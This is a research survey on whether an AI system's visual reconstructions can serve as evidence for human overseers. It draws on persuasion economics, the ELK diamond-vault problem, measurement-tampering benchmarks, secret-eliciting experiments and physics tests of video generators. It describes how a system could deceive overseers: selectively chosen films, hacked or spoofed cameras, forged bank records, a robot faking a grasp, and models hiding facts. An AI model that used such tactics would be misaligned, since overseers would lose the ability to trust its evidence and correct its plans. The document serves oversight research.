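A prosecutor could build a similar test out of simulations by rendering every skid with friction of 0.8. If real friction is never higher than that, every driver who was speeding will appear to be speeding, but so will some who were under the limit on slippery roads. With friction of 0.8, any skid longer than 24 metres on this road looks like speeding, but with friction of 0.5 the threshold is about 39 metres. Innocent drivers would still be convicted even if the prosecutor announced the choice of 0.8 in advance, applied it to every case and published every film.

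The judge in the example is easier to persuade than any real criminal court, which would treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. If the judge convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least p, and p is above 0.3, the same calculation gives a conviction rate of 0.3/p. Requiring 90 per cent certainty cuts convictions from 60 in 100 to about 33, of which about 3 are wrongful. An overseer can therefore limit this kind of persuasion by demanding strong evidence before approving a risky plan, but this will also block some good plans when the evidence is weak.

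The judge's knowledge of the test also matters. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor could not gain more by communicating with a rational audience in any other way. That limit does not protect an overseer who takes films at face value. Such an overseer would approve whenever the AI system could find one convincing film in the admissible set.

Researchers have already given language models the prosecutor's role. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the instructions permit 31 persuasion strategies and forbid 11. The model may not fabricate or exaggerate evidence, but its goal is still to maximise the chance of conviction. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor honestly presents the evidence in favour of one innocent defendant, but suggests that another, whose location data places her at a party, could have slipped out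 to commit the crime. The strategy depends partly on honesty in some cases, because a judge would ignore a prosecutor who called everyone guilty.

### When a sceptical audience can force disclosure

Two economics papers reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst, the seller does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman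 who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them.

The same reasoning could apply to the skid. Suppose everyone knows that the driver's lawyers tested the road on the day of the crash. If they withhold the result, a sceptical jury will assume that friction was 0.8, the worst value for the driver. Lawyers whose test gave 0.7 would therefore publish it. Once they do, silence looks even worse for lawyers who don't, and only those with a result of 0.8 have nothing to gain by publishing.

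This holds only if the presenter cannot lie and if checking claims and disclosing information take no money or effort. The audience must also know that the presenter has the information, and must assume the worst when it is missing. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

An overseer often can't do that, because the AI system knows more than the overseer does. Suppose that only half of all drivers' lawyers test the road, that nobody can tell which half, and that friction is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Lawyers who get a result of 0.5 publish it, so the silent ones either got 0.8 or never ran a test. A jury that hears nothing should put the chance that friction was 0.8 at two-thirds. That is higher than the one-half it started with but far from certain, so a lawyer can still benefit from withholding a bad result, because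 the jury can't distinguish them from a lawyer who has no result.

The party presenting a reconstruction can also make it impossible to check by withholding the necessary information. Chatterjee recounts *Perma Research v. Singer* (1976), in which a federal appeals court accepted expert testimony based on a simulation even though the plaintiff had refused to hand over the underlying data.

Limited attention is another problem. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the available facts, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst he saw, so he is not exactly fooled, but he never learns how bad they are. An incident commander with time to watch only two clips would be in the same position if an AI system chose them from a thousand.

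Scepticism can only bring out information that somebody has. If nobody tested the road, the defence has nothing to disclose, and its silence is not evidence about the road's friction.

An overseer could partly address this by requiring a permanent log of every simulation the system runs, so that the system cannot discard the unfavourable ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention comparable rules for people. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and leading medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. But the prosecutor in their model already reports everything, and still gets 60 convictions by designing the investigation. A log would not ensure that the system runs the right simulations, so the overseer also has to decide, before the system runs anything, which inputs to vary, over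 what range, and where to put the camera.

### Showing the extremes or the whole set

A more direct remedy is to show more than one film. *Uncertainty in Accident Reconstruction Calculations* (1994) describes a standard method in which an investigator tries all combinations of the input values and reports the highest and lowest results. For the skid, this would mean showing one film at 62 km/h and another at 78 km/h.

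Showing both films works well when they support the same decision. If the limit had been 50 km/h, the driver would have been speeding in every film in the set, and if it had been 90, in none, so the court would not need to know the friction. With a limit of 70, the two films show that the skid mark does not establish whether the driver was speeding. The court could not have learned this from either film alone.

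The extremes can also suggest what evidence to look for. In the fast film the skid lasts about 2.8 seconds, and in the slow one about 3.5. If a nearby security camera recorded the sound of the tyres, the length of the squeal could show whether the car was speeding, because a skid longer than about 3.1 seconds would mean it was under the limit.

When there is no such evidence, the overseer needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty. British police have traditionally reported the minimum speed, which gives the suspect the benefit of the doubt, although the Royal Society notes a shift towards best estimates. A cautious commander would instead assume the worst. If any plausible film shows fire on the eastern road before four, the safest course may be to use another route. But if the set of films is wide enough, every route will have a disaster in at least one of them, and the commander still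 has to choose a route.

With more unknowns, the number of films quickly becomes impractical. Two uncertain inputs have four combinations of high and low values, but ten have 1,024. At ten seconds each, those films would take nearly three hours to watch. A simulated pedestrian alone may have several dozen body segments, each with its own settings. One alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the program runs many times with randomly chosen inputs and records how much the results vary. But a summary of a thousand results is a number or a chart, and a strict version of the visual restriction would forbid both.

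Extreme inputs do not always produce the extreme outcomes either. A strong wind might drive the fire across the eastern road early enough for the flames there to burn out by three, while a weak wind might never bring the fire that far. Only a moderate wind would put flames on the road at four. A commander who saw only the films for the strongest and weakest winds would wrongly conclude that the road was safe at that time.

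More information can also lead to worse decisions. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system that learns when to give a person extra information, showing it only when it expects a large enough improvement in the person's decision. On benchmark datasets, this worked better than showing everything or showing nothing. The result supports selecting films for a busy overseer, but the system was trained to improve the person's decisions, and one trained to win approval might select quite different films.

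Even an overseer with time to watch every film could not tell from them how likely each one was, and the chance that the driver was speeding depends on this. It is 53 per cent if all friction values from 0.5 to 0.8 are equally likely, 38 per cent with the range in Marks's table for worn, dry asphalt, and 3 per cent with the range for the same asphalt when wet. Marks argues that experts should tell the court in plain language how certain they are about each part of their evidence. An AI system restricted to visual reconstructions could not do this.

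Somebody also has to decide how wide the set is. In a worked example for American prosecutors, the National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2003) recommends resolving every uncertainty in the defendant's favour. The example lowers the measured friction from 0.80 to 0.76 and the skid from 140 feet to 139. This reduces the estimated speed only from about 58 miles per hour to about 56, although the method sounds generous. An AI system that sets its own ranges could likewise appear open about uncertainty while leaving out every film that would change the overseer's mind.

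Finally, the set of films may not include the true sequence of events. The skid formula gives the speed at the start of the visible mark, but the Royal Society notes that a car can lose a few miles per hour before its tyres begin to leave one. The driver may have been going faster than 78 km/h when braking began. If the simulator starts the braking where the mark starts, even the film with the highest speed may show the car going too slowly, and comparing the films will not reveal the error.

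## What footage leaves out

A film can get the speed, friction and camera position right and still omit the fact that should determine the decision. The second premise of the case for the visual restriction is that the footage would show whatever matters to the decision. Christiano and colleagues built their 2021 report around an overseer who relies on this premise when choosing between an AI system's plans. In their scenario, the overseer can approve a disastrous plan even though the predicted footage is accurate.

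### The diamond in the vault

The report describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with sensors, traps and other devices that a computer can operate in complicated combinations. The AI system that runs it has two parts. A predictor uses the start of a video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, such as opening a trapdoor, to predict the rest of the video. A planner searches for a sequence whose predicted video ends with the diamond still on its pedestal.

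Watching the video works for simple plans. If a thief walks in, the trapdoor opens and the thief falls through it, anyone watching can follow what happened. But the planner also tries plans that are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these lose the diamond while producing a video identical to one in which it is safe. One plan might let the thief swap the diamond for a replica. Another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on an empty pedestal.

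The predictor has correctly done its task of predicting what the camera will record, and it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The essay *core assumptions of elk*, which quotes the report at length, lists this lack of deceptive intent as an assumption, along with the assumption that a thief or a plan could fool any combination of sensors. The planner causes the problem by giving the same score to every plan whose footage looks good. Suppose that out of 100,000 plans, 5 protect the diamond and 15 fake its presence. If the planner picks at random among the 20 with perfect footage, it has a three in four chance of leaving the vault empty, and the overseer will approve whichever plan it picks. Better thieves would make this worse, because fewer plans would protect the diamond while the footage would be no harder to fake.

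So this footage is no better as evidence than a film made from the system's own claim, even though the simulation behind it is sound.

Footage can mislead in this way without any tampering. Suppose an AI system assigns fire crews, and the incident commander judges its plans by predicted footage from six traffic cameras. Plans that keep the fire away from the cameras will look best, even if the houses between the cameras burn.

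### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

The predictor's internal state may contain information that the footage doesn't show. For example, to predict what a hacked camera will record, the predictor may first have to infer that someone will hack the camera. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting such information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They start with a third network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

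People supply the correct training answers for situations simple enough for them to understand. *ELK Proposal*, a post that suggests one solution, explains why two very different reporters would get all of these answers right. A direct translator puts into words the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is. A human simulator states what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

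| Situation | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief falls through the trapdoor | Diamond on pedestal | "The diamond is there" | "The diamond is there" |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is gone" |
| The thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera | Diamond on pedestal | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is there" |

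The two reporters give different answers only when the camera has been hacked, and the training data cannot include such cases because people would not know the right answer. Training might even favour the human simulator, because translating the predictor's state probably gets harder as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while imitating a person's conclusions stays about as hard.

Under the visual restriction there is no reporter. The overseer watches the video and draws a conclusion, which is the very process that the human simulator imitates. If v is the video and H(v) is what the overseer concludes from it, then

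H(v) is the same in both worlds whenever v is the same in both worlds

The direct translator's answer depends on the predictor's internal state, which can differ even when the videos are identical. Using a more careful or better trained overseer changes H, but the conclusion still depends only on v. From footage alone, the overseer can therefore learn what a viewer would conclude, but not what else the predictor has inferred.

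A defender of the restriction could reply that it loses nothing, because an overseer who gets an answer in words can't tell which reporter gave it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support. In the paper, an answer is honest if it states what the system considers most probable. The paper proves that training based only on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if every piece of feedback is correct. If the person giving feedback would make mistakes in some situation outside training, the training may instead produce a system that says whatever that person would believe. If the feedback itself contains mistakes that follow a pattern a system can learn, every system that performs optimally will be dishonest, because reproducing the mistakes earns more reward than telling the truth.

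The theorem shows only that dishonest systems are possible. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of several equally capable systems, so it might not apply to a method that inspects a system's internals and favours honest ones. But switching from words to pictures doesn't seem to help. If people reward a system for pictures they judge accurate, it may learn to draw what they expect to see.

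### More cameras

Installing more sensors makes many kinds of fakery harder, especially if they are of different types, such as a camera, a scale and a microphone. But a good replica looks as real on fifty cameras as on one. More sensors also don't change which reporter training produces. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that a human simulator can predict all the readings and then output what a person would conclude from all of them.

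The overseer could keep some sensors secret. In one version of this idea, the predictor never has to predict the secret sensors' readings, but people look at them before answering the training questions. The Center objects that a capable system may notice the extra sensors or guess their locations from people's past behavior.

*some hacky elk ideas* uses secret sensors in a more promising way, as a cross-check. The predictor forecasts every sensor, but the planner's score depends only on the ordinary ones. The planner chooses the actions A that maximise

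E[u(later ordinary readings) | earlier ordinary readings, A]

where u measures how good the readings look. The secret sensors do not appear in this expression, so the planner gains nothing by fooling them. If fooling them takes any effort that it could spend on the ordinary sensors, it will leave them alone. The overseer can then compare the two sets of predictions, and a mismatch suggests tampering.

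The cross-check can fail by accident, because a screen placed some distance in front of two neighbouring cameras fools both, even if the planner meant to fool only one. The check also becomes less reliable each time designers use it, since revising the system after every mismatch until the mismatches stop may produce one that fools all the sensors. One commenter on the proposal therefore thought the check should serve only as a last line of defence, and that a single alarm should make the designers start over.

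A thief, unlike the planner, has a reason to fool the secret sensors too. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, comparing earlier and later images may expose a fake. But a thief who has the real diamond can copy the flaw. The readings are then the same whether or not the diamond is still in the vault, so the predictor can predict them without computing whether it is. Even an honest reporter might then have nothing to report. The ELK problem assumes that the predictor contains the answer, which may not hold for the most skilful deceptions.

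### Imaginary cameras

With a simulated scene, an overseer can ask for the view from behind the pedestal or from inside the camera housing without installing anything. This would be the most permissive form of the visual restriction, because the overseer could choose any viewpoint.

To build such a system, people would place real sensors at random positions and train a model to predict each one's readings from a description of its location. They could then describe a sensor that doesn't exist and ask what it would show. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons why the answer might mislead. Every sensor in the training data was real, so the model's predictions could be strange when it detects that a sensor is imaginary. And if the sensor had been real, whoever tampered with the others might have found it and tampered with it too, in which case an accurate prediction would show a safe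 diamond.

*ELK Proposal* contains a counterexample that closely resembles the visual restriction. The post proposed making an AI system do part of its thinking through a simulated human mind, in the hope that it would have to explain the situation to that mind accurately. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the system could instead send the simulated person several video feeds, each accurately showing what an imaginary camera would record. In training, these feeds would give the person an accurate understanding of events. In a later situation that would fool the imaginary cameras too, the system would know that the diamond was gone, but the person would not. The post's author accepted that this defeated the proposal.

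The system could also draw its internal representation of the scene, including the empty pedestal that the hacked camera hides. It would then be a direct translator that answers in pictures. But people could check its drawings only for scenes they already understood, so training could just as easily produce a system that draws what a person would infer from the footage.

People could also investigate after the event, for example by having an AI system help them build an X-ray machine and point it at the pedestal. This fails if someone has also tampered with the instruments that record the result. An experiment designed by an AI system could even itself involve tampering, and produce alarming evidence about a vault where nothing was wrong.

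These counterexamples show only what could happen. The Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, and it did not estimate how probable the failures are. In one example, tiny machines take the diamond apart and imitate it in every experiment. A commander deciding about a road faces more ordinary risks, and a second camera on the far side of the hill might be very useful.

### Whether a picture looks normal for the normal reason

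Comparing footage with other footage cannot expose a perfect fake. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes examining how the predictor arrives at its footage. Researchers would start with cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there, and explain how the predictor's internal calculations led it to predict a diamond. They would then test whether the same explanation holds for each new prediction.

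The image of a diamond normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The test would detect this difference if the predictor's calculations reflect it. It would then also detect a swap for an atom-for-atom replica, because the normal explanation does not involve anyone replacing the diamond.

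But things can also look normal for unusual and harmless reasons. If crews keep the eastern road open by spraying a fire retardant new to the predictor, the road will look clear for a new reason, and a strict test would raise a false alarm. A looser test might miss a hacked camera. Nobody has yet found a general way to tell these cases apart. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview from the Alignment Research Center, no one has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the Center has mostly set it aside for now.

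*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors that read a language model's internal features and flag cases that differ from those in training. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them.

The Alignment Research Center's contest for ELK solutions in early 2022 drew 197 proposals. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes worlds that look identical on camera. The Center pointed out that a reporter could earn this reward by making up differences at random. An overseer who demanded more varied footage would have the same problem, since invented details also add variety.

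### Experiments with faked measurements

In a well-known case from 2017 of footage fooling its viewers, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people compare short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. Training had rewarded whatever looked like a grasp from that angle, so the robot could fool people without understanding them and without anyone hacking the camera. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

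Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied more elaborate fakes in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They turned the diamond vault into thousands of short computer programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, lets a "protector" and a "robber" act, and then runs three checks, which test the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always pass. The robber then takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

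The researchers first trained a language model, the counterpart of the predictor, to predict the results of the checks. They then tried to make it detect fakes without telling it which cases were fake. For the vault, they gave it 5,000 trusted examples, in which the checks were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. One in five of the untrusted examples that passed every check had no diamond.

They built three other datasets on the same plan. The table shows prediction accuracy as the chance that the model scores a check that passes higher than one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. "Ceiling" is the performance of a detector trained on the true answers, which an overseer would not have.

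| Dataset | What the checks examine | Accuracy in predicting checks | Result for detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.97 | Four techniques beat simple methods but fell short of the ceiling |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | 0.92 | The best technique beat simple methods but was far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
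| Edited texts | Signs that a particular edit took place | 0.84 | The best technique beat simple methods but fell short of the ceiling |
| Computer functions | Results of test cases | 0.77 | Simple methods did better than most of the new techniques |

One of the most successful techniques used tampering that fooled only some of the checks. If the vault passes the shine check but fails the hardness check, something odd has probably happened. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell such inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that fooled every check, and on the stories it was the best method they tried. Probes trained only on trusted stories tended to rate fake successes as more genuine than real ones.

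These results suggest that a model's internal state can reveal fakes that do not show up in the measurements. The evidence is limited, because the researchers wrote the tampering into the datasets themselves and used small models that read text instead of video. The method also depends on probing the model's internal state. The visual restriction does not require or provide access to that state, so an overseer who receives only footage could not use the method.

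More recent experiments study secrets kept by language models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word by questioning the model and by examining its internals. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, they trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue.

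That is a difficulty for the visual restriction, because the most effective method relied on the model's words. An overseer could ban a system from arguing in words and still let auditors question it in private. But these secrets were single facts that the researchers had planted and could check, and nobody can check the answer about the vault in the same way.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The model would ideally learn what changes as oversight improves and extrapolate beyond any real overseer. Friedl and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether it would do so. The model might tell the truth, or it might imitate an evaluator only slightly better than the best one in training.

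### What no camera records

In the vault, anyone standing at the pedestal could at least see what the footage leaves out, but other facts would not be visible from any angle.

Footage leaves out intentions, among other things. The animation in the *Serge* case showed where each bullet went, but the jury also had to decide whether Michael Serge had fired in self-defence. Similarly, in footage of an AI system's plan, a robot that delivers medicine because it is reliable looks the same as one that will stop delivering it when nobody is watching.

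Footage doesn't show legal status either. If the diamond's owner sells it overnight, the video stays the same even though the diamond now belongs to someone else. Footage of a person signing a contract doesn't show whether the contract is valid.

Software is a harder case because so much of it appears on screens. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so an accurate film of the tests would not reveal the error. In one of their stories, an AI that has to earn $5 billion in two months instead forges the bank's website and transaction records, and a video of the website would accurately record the forged page.

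A statistical harm is a difference between rates, but footage can show it only one person at a time. Suppose a factory's emissions raise the share of residents who develop a certain cancer within ten years from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100. Film of a randomly chosen resident is 1.5 times as likely to show the cancer if the emissions are harmful as if they are not, and about equally likely to show no cancer either way. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, an investigator would need to follow about 3,800 people near the factory and as many elsewhere. At ten seconds each, their films would last 21 hours. A count of the cases would be more useful, but the strict restriction forbids it.

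Footage also leaves out some slow harms. A time-lapse film can compress thirty years of coastal erosion into a minute, but it can't show a gradual loss of trust in a court or a bank.

Putting an instrument in the frame helps with some of these omissions. A gas meter beside the road shows dangerous gas that is invisible on camera, and a thermometer shows heat. But the overseer then depends on the instrument's reading, and the maker of a reconstruction can make it show any reading they choose.

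### Which claims suit the restriction

A claim is visual enough if its being false would change how the film looks. To test this, the overseer should compare the film with the false case that would look most like success, as with the hacked camera in the vault. Comparing it with an obvious failure, such as a road covered in flames, is not enough.

| Claim | What footage can show | What it may leave out |
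|---|---|---|
| The car hit the pedestrian before it stopped | The positions and movements of both | Little, if the view is clear |
| The eastern road will be passable at four | Flames, smoke, fallen trees, traffic | Toxic gas, a bridge weakened by heat, stretches out of view |
| The diamond is still in the vault | An object that looks like it | Whether it is the same object |
| The program works | Tests that pass | Inputs that nobody tried |
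| The driver meant to hit the pedestrian | The path of the car | The driver's state of mind |
| The factory raises the risk of cancer | Individual patients | The rate in the population |

The restriction suits physical events that are brief, in plain view and hard to fake, such as the collision. This class is useful because it includes many accidents and much of what robots do, but it leaves out many of the decisions for which an overseer would most want a more knowledgeable system's help, such as whether to approve a drug or install new software.

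Most real plans involve both claims that footage can show and claims that it can't. The commander could accept footage as evidence about flames on the road but ask for an engineer's readings from the bridge. If the system could present only visual reconstructions, those readings would not be allowed, and a system trained to win approval would have an incentive to prefer plans whose harms don't appear in footage. The overseer would therefore have to list the invisible dangers before watching anything and treat each one as unresolved until other evidence settles it.

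## Whether generated footage follows the model's beliefs and the laws of physics

Even when a danger would be visible, footage is good evidence only if it follows from both what the model believes and how the world works. The third premise of the case for the visual restriction is that it does, though footage could follow from one without the other.

In the 30-metre skid example, suppose an AI system estimates that friction was 0.8, which puts the driver at 78 km/h, but runs the simulator with friction of 0.5. The film shows a car skidding from 62 km/h. It would pass a test of physics because it obeys physics throughout, but fail a test of honesty because it contradicts the system's own estimate. Now suppose another system wrongly believes that a loaded car always slides farther than an empty one with the same grip. Its film would pass the honesty test because it shows exactly what the system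 believes, but fail the physics test because the car's mass cancels out of the skid formula.

### How a physics engine and a video generator make a frame

A physics engine stores the state of the scene as numbers and updates them in small steps of time. For a skidding car with speed v and position x, each step of length Δt could be

new speed = v − fgΔt

new position = x + vΔt

where f is friction and g is gravity, as before. With friction of 0.65 and 30 steps a second, the car loses about 0.21 metres per second at each step. A renderer then draws the car at its new position.

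Errors can come from the inputs, missing equations or the time steps. The rule above moves the car at its old speed throughout each step, so it makes a 30-metre skid about 33 centimetres too long. Steps one-tenth as long would reduce the error to about 3 centimetres. Long steps can also let a ball pass through a thin wall in a crude simulator, because a ball moving at 20 metres per second covers 67 centimetres between steps. An engineer can look for such errors by reading the program or running it again with shorter steps.

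Most current video generators work differently. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, describe the usual design, called a diffusion model. It starts with random noise in place of a compressed video and changes the noise a little at a time until it becomes a clip:

new Z = Z + Δt × d(Z, t)

Here Z is the whole compressed clip, d is the change that a neural network predicts, and t measures progress from noise to finished video, not time within the scene. A decoder then expands Z into frames.

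This formula has no terms for friction or gravity. Anything the network has learned about them is spread across billions of numbers, which training adjusted to make the output resemble real footage. An engineer therefore can't look up a friction value, and using smaller steps won't correct something the network has learned wrongly.

### Tests of physical accuracy

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, a test based on real recordings of 66 small experiments, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. In one experiment, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck in the middle of the row, and the dominoes beyond the duck should stay up. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a recording or a single frame, and must produce the next five seconds.

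The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and how closely the pixels match. Because two recordings of the same experiment differ slightly, the researchers scaled the score so that the second recording gets 100.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found problems with the test itself. Of the 198 recordings that generators have to match, 69 had unclear written descriptions, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One description said that a ball rolled towards a rubber duck but not how fast, so nobody could have predicted the result with confidence. The researchers corrected these faults and changed the scoring to give every recording equal weight. Scores on the corrected test are not comparable with scores on the original.

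Comparison with a recording has another drawback, because a video can be physically possible and still differ from what happened that day. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by checking two objects in the same video against each other. If two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps, they should reach the bottom together. For arrival times t₁ and t₂, the score is

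1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

Blocks that arrive after 1 and 1.5 seconds score 0.8. Each block may look natural alone, and a viewer would notice the error only by comparing them.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of measurement to 40 tasks, including light, liquids, magnets and melting ice. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. Most of the score depends on such measurements, and 15 per cent depends on whether the video is coherent and shows the experiment.

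Scores have risen quickly. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that scored about twice as high on the original Physics-IQ as the best generator of early 2025. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) scored highest of 17 models on the corrected test in September 2026.

| Test and date | Best generator | Score | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ, January 2025 | VideoPoet, continuing a video | 29.5 | 100 for a second recording | Motamed and colleagues |
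| Physics-IQ, June 2026 | Cosmos3-Super, continuing a video | 59.7 | 100 for a second recording | *Cosmos 3* |
| Physics-IQ Verified, September 2026 | StrucPhysVideo, starting from an image | 45.5 | 100 for a second recording | *StrucPhysVideo* |
| Principia, September 2026 | Wan2.2-14B | 0.42 | 1 for perfect agreement | Thozhiyoor and colleagues |
| World Models' Last Exam, October 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 97.5 for animations calculated from equations (physics only) | Gao and colleagues |

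The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. All eight generators that Gao and colleagues tested scored above 93 at showing liquid settle to the same level in connected containers, but none scored above 15 at showing what happens to the water level when floating ice with a stone inside it melts. In Principia, Google's Omni scored 0.85 on the sliding blocks but 0.05 on collisions. A commander would therefore need to know how well a generator predicts fire in particular, which none of these scores measure.

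A generator can also change after someone has tested it. Rädsch and colleagues ran OpenAI's Sora 2 on the same test with the same descriptions at different times. It scored 40.6 in October 2025, 16.0 in December 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the usual variation between runs. Rewriting the descriptions to suit the model raised the April score to 26.5. An overseer who relies on a generator hosted by someone else would have to keep testing it with the same kind of instructions the AI system gives it.

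Generators can score higher on physics tests when they take fewer steps from noise to video. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) examines why, and whether the gain reflects more realistic outcomes or only a change in how much the videos vary.

### Realistic videos with wrong physics

Visual realism is a poor guide to physical accuracy. Motamed and colleagues showed a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pairs of videos and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right only 55.6 per cent of the time for the original Sora, barely better than guessing, which made Sora's videos the most realistic by this measure. Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10 out of 100, partly because it often cut between camera angles despite instructions not to, which lowers the score. Across all eight generators, they found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, although eight is too few to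 rule out a moderate one.

Later tests also found that generated videos can look good but get the physics wrong. The six generators tested in Principia all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality, but between 0.15 and 0.42 on physics. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, every video of a falling object passed the check for coherence, yet the average score for that task was only 27. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) reports that Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but 0.69 and 0.68 for physics.

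Generated footage can contain large errors that are still easy to accept. Motamed and colleagues gave the generator Runway Gen 3 a scene in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Each frame of the resulting video looked fine, but a candle appeared out of nowhere and the match lit it.

By contrast, the animations that scored 97.5 were simple two-dimensional drawings. Gao and colleagues calculated each object's position from the relevant equations, so they knew in advance that the motion was correct. They used these animations to check their measuring tools, but the result also suggests that an overseer should prefer a plain drawing of calculated motion to a lifelike video of unknown origin.

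Having a second AI system check the footage may not help much. Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked four models that can interpret video whether clips obeyed the laws of motion. The best was right about two-thirds of the time, and the others did little or no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Newer models may do better. For now, measuring the motion with tracking software seems safer than asking a model to judge it, at least for events simple enough to measure.

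### Whether the footage shows what the model believes

A language model that reasons about a fire or a crash usually needs a separate program to draw the scene. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra plans the next event and a video generator draws a short clip of it. Software then checks whether the clip shows the event. If it doesn't, the generator tries again from different random noise. After a fixed number of failures, the system accepts the clip closest to the plan.

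Planning made the videos more accurate. On the corrected Physics-IQ, adding the planner raised the score of the generator MiniMax H3 from 36.4 to 38.4 when it started from an image, and from 42.9 to 47.4 when it continued a video. Without the planner, MiniMax H3 drew an egg hitting a rock and bouncing off intact. The language model's expectations therefore influence the footage but don't fully determine it.

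If a language model correctly expects the egg to break but the generated video shows it intact, an overseer who sees only the video won't learn what the model believes. The visual restriction has then replaced a true claim with a false picture, even though nobody tried to deceive the overseer. In the same way, a commander might ignore a correct warning about the eastern road because the generator showed the fire dying out. Letting the model say in words that the footage is wrong would fix this, but the restriction forbids that kind of free explanation.

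The generator itself might also represent physics more accurately than its videos show, which would be a form of latent knowledge. To test this, Esmati and colleagues ran three generators in reverse, from finished video back to noise, on videos of possible and impossible events, and trained probes on the generators' internal states. For the best generator, the probes distinguished possible from impossible events about 81 per cent of the time. Similar probes applied to the compressed videos did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the generators contain physical information that their output may not reflect.

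Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes that conclusion. A diffusion model calculates its output from its internal states, so a probe may do better on those states than on the output only because the information is easier to read there. Ghorbani looked for hidden knowledge in models that generate human movement, whose output is easy to check because it is a list of joint positions. At each stage, these models estimate the finished movement. Ghorbani tested whether adding the internal state to that estimate improved predictions of the final movement's physics.

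For balance and for whether the body was off the ground, the internal state improved the prediction by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It clearly helped only in predicting how fast a jumping body falls, where it added about 0.08 early in the process in one family of models, and this advantage faded as the movement took shape. Ghorbani also returned to the compressed videos in which Esmati and colleagues' probes had found nothing. A simple measure of how much each part of the picture changed between frames was enough to pick the possible event from a pair 78 per cent of the time.

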